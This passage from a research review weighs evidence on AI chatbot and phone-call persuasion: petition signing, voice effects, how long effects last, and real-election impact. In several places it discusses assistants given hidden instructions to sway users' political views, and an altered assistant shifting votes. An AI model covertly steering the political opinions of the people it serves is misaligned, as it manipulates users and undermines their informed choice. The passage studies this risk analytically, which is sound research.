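Within each experiment, the conditions that changed opinions most did not also produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second.

There are too few conditions to rule out a real relationship. Based on the number of conditions, the interval for the first correlation runs from about −0.5 to 0.5, and for the second from about −0.6 to 0.8. The correlations also describe prompts and models rather than people, so they do not show that participants signed petitions they disagreed with, or that changing someone's mind has no effect on what they do.

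The randomised comparison of prompts is more convincing. In the second experiment, the prompt to give facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at producing signatures.

| Strategy | Effect on signing, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Free choice among all the strategies | 23.7 |
| Making a concrete plan for when and how to act | 21.2 |
| Asking for small commitments, then larger ones | 20.6 |
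| Facts about the issue | 16.2 |

Participants' own reports fit this pattern. In conditions where they said they had learned more, their opinions moved more (a correlation of about 0.86 in both experiments), but they did not sign more. Ranking prompts by their effect on opinions, as in the 2025 trials of Hackenburg and colleagues, may therefore be a poor guide to which prompt would raise the most money or signatures. All the strategies produced many signatures, though, so for actions the choice of strategy matters less than whether people have the conversation at all.

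An exploratory analysis suggests why the two outcomes differ. The conversation changed opinions mostly among people who did not already support the petition, and increased signing mostly among those who did. It gave supporters a reason to act on a view they already held. This changes what Hovland's argument implies for AI, because a campaign that reaches mainly its own supporters will change few minds but will reach the people a chatbot can most easily persuade to sign.

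Signing a petition is still easy, and participants did it during a paid survey, minutes after a chat about that petition. Voting takes more effort, and switching candidates is a bigger step than signing. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that in Lin and colleagues' American election experiment, the conversations seldom moved people enough to change how they planned to vote.

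### Persuasion by telephone

Campaigns have long used phone calls, and an AI can now make them. In May and June 2025, Ethan Busby, a political scientist at Brigham Young University, and colleagues there and at Purdue University had an AI phone about 4,300 American adults recruited by the survey company Verasight. The team randomly assigned participants to discuss spending on defence or on aid to the poor with a male- or female-sounding caller. Dolan (2026) describes the experiment, published in *PNAS*, in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive*.

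The calls lasted two or three minutes, according to the Russian newspaper Век in *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026). Software transcribed the person's speech, GPT-4o wrote a reply, and one of 14 synthetic voices read it out. The AI asked for the person's view and then argued for the opposite one. On average, people's answers moved towards the position the AI argued for. They moved more on defence than on aid to the poor, and women's answers tended to move more than men's.

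The size of the average shift is hard to interpret because neither Dolan nor Век describes a group that received no persuasive call. If the experiment had no such group, some of the shift is probably regression to the mean. The comparison between male and female voices does not have this problem, and it showed no overall difference.

The evidence on stereotypes is less settled. *The Sound of Persuasion*, the research group's own summary, reports "important penalties" for female voices that took positions at odds with gender stereotypes. Век describes the penalty as small and exploratory, and says it needs further testing. A difference that appears in one subgroup without an overall effect often shrinks when someone repeats the study.

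Everyone in the experiment got a call, so it does not show whether voice persuades better than text. *The AI's Poker Face* calls the evidence on that comparison sparse. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports an early test in which AI voices were less persuasive than human ones. The test included more than 3,800 people in US states without a close Senate race. Spoken conversations with the model had 65% of the effect of conversations with a human, and recorded AI clips had 78% of the effect of human recordings.

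Speech may remove AI's advantage of producing long messages quickly. People talk at about 150 words a minute, so a three-minute call fits at most about 450 words from both sides combined. A similar limit on length and speed erased AI's lead over champion debaters in the text trials of Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues. To measure the effect of the medium, researchers would have to randomly assign people to hear or read the same model with the same instructions.

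Automated calls can reach many people outside a survey. Hu, Yu and Liang (2025), in *The AI Voice Assortment Problem*, report five randomised field experiments with 123,946 chatbot calls by businesses. They compared kinds of voice and found that the best one depends on the situation. Such calls get a message to people, but a customer has more reason to listen to a company than a voter has to argue with a machine about defence spending.

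### How long the effects last

Even an effect that reaches many people matters little to an election if it disappears before the vote. The table lists the trials that measured opinions again later. The last column shows the later effect as a share of the initial effect.

| Conversation | Time until follow-up | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Social media, hidden instruction (Velez and colleagues) | 3 weeks | 58% |
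| British political issues, GPT-4o (*Levers*) | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| College fees, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Chen and colleagues, 2025) | 5 weeks | 58% |
| Election candidates (Lin and colleagues) | Over a month | About a third |
| Social media, hidden instruction (Velez and colleagues) | About 9 weeks | 16%, not significant |
| British policies (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues) | 5 to 10 months | 15% |

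After about a month, between a third and three fifths of the effect usually remains, but the effect of the conspiracy dialogues had not declined significantly after two months. One possible reason is that people who learn that a particular claim is false retain that knowledge, whereas they keep hearing new arguments on both sides of an issue like taxes. The *GPT-4o System Card* reports that spoken conversations had an effect of only 0.8% a week later.

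The decline seems to be fast at first and slower afterwards. If 39% of an effect survived each month, less than 1% would be left after five months. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that about 15% remained, although their interval is roughly 3% to 26%. One explanation is that the first measurement includes both a lasting change and a temporary one, for example because the arguments are still fresh in people's minds or because they want to please the researchers.

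Campaigns would therefore do better to hold these conversations shortly before a vote. A company with its own assistant could instead repeat its message for months, but the effect showed no sign of building up in the eight-week trial.

### Overstated effects or unused capacity?

Many commentators conclude that survey experiments exaggerate the danger. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts that models can persuade but thinks getting someone's attention is harder, and expects this to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future. Chen and colleagues estimated that AI conversations would cost less per persuaded voter than ordinary campaigning, but the lower cost does not help much if few voters want to have these conversations.

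*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) found no persuasion effects in the American midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli also notes that the influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject had reached almost no real audience.

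Most of this evidence concerns reach, not how persuasive a conversation is. Advertisements made with AI don't involve a conversation, and a poll error of four points could easily hide a one-point effect in the other direction. The figures on text messages are more relevant. Tadepalli cites a CBS News report, *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, in which a campaign said that 1.7% of the voters it targeted had replied to its chatbot. If each of them had moved by 10 points, the average among targeted voters would have changed by 0.17 points, which no poll could detect. Some campaigns also used such texts mainly to hear from voters, so a short exchange was not always a failed attempt to persuade.

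Others see the survey results as a measure of what AI could do if people used it differently. The *Nature* commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* estimates that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point and suggests that AI persuasion "operates on a different scale". That comparison is partly unfair because it sets advertising in real campaigns against conversations in surveys, where guaranteed attention makes advertisements look powerful too. When Chen, Kalla and Le tested both on college fees in the same survey, the chatbots' effect was only about one and a half times that of the advertisement.

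The idea that models have unused persuasive capacity is still sound. In the eight-week trial, an overt conversation had a large effect on voters, so the small effect of the hidden instruction does not show that people resist AI arguments in general. If more people began political conversations themselves, the share who receive a message would rise even if the models did not change. A small average effect could also be harmful. If 30% of voters used an altered assistant and it shifted 1% of them to one side, that side would gain 0.3 percentage points, enough to decide a very close election. The trial cannot establish whether the share of users whose vote would shift is zero, 1% or 3%, and the effect would probably be smaller for well-known candidates than for basic income.

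For now, chatbots have few openings to persuade voters in ordinary use. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for the last week of September 2026, five weeks before the midterms. Elections or voting came up in about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude, and requests for advice on how to vote in about 0.01%. Shares of conversations understate how many people are involved. In the trial, mentions in 3.4% of conversations reached 60% of users. Someone who asks a chatbot how to vote is also already exposed to the message and may well be undecided. Such requests are probably the part of ordinary use that most resembles the survey experiments.
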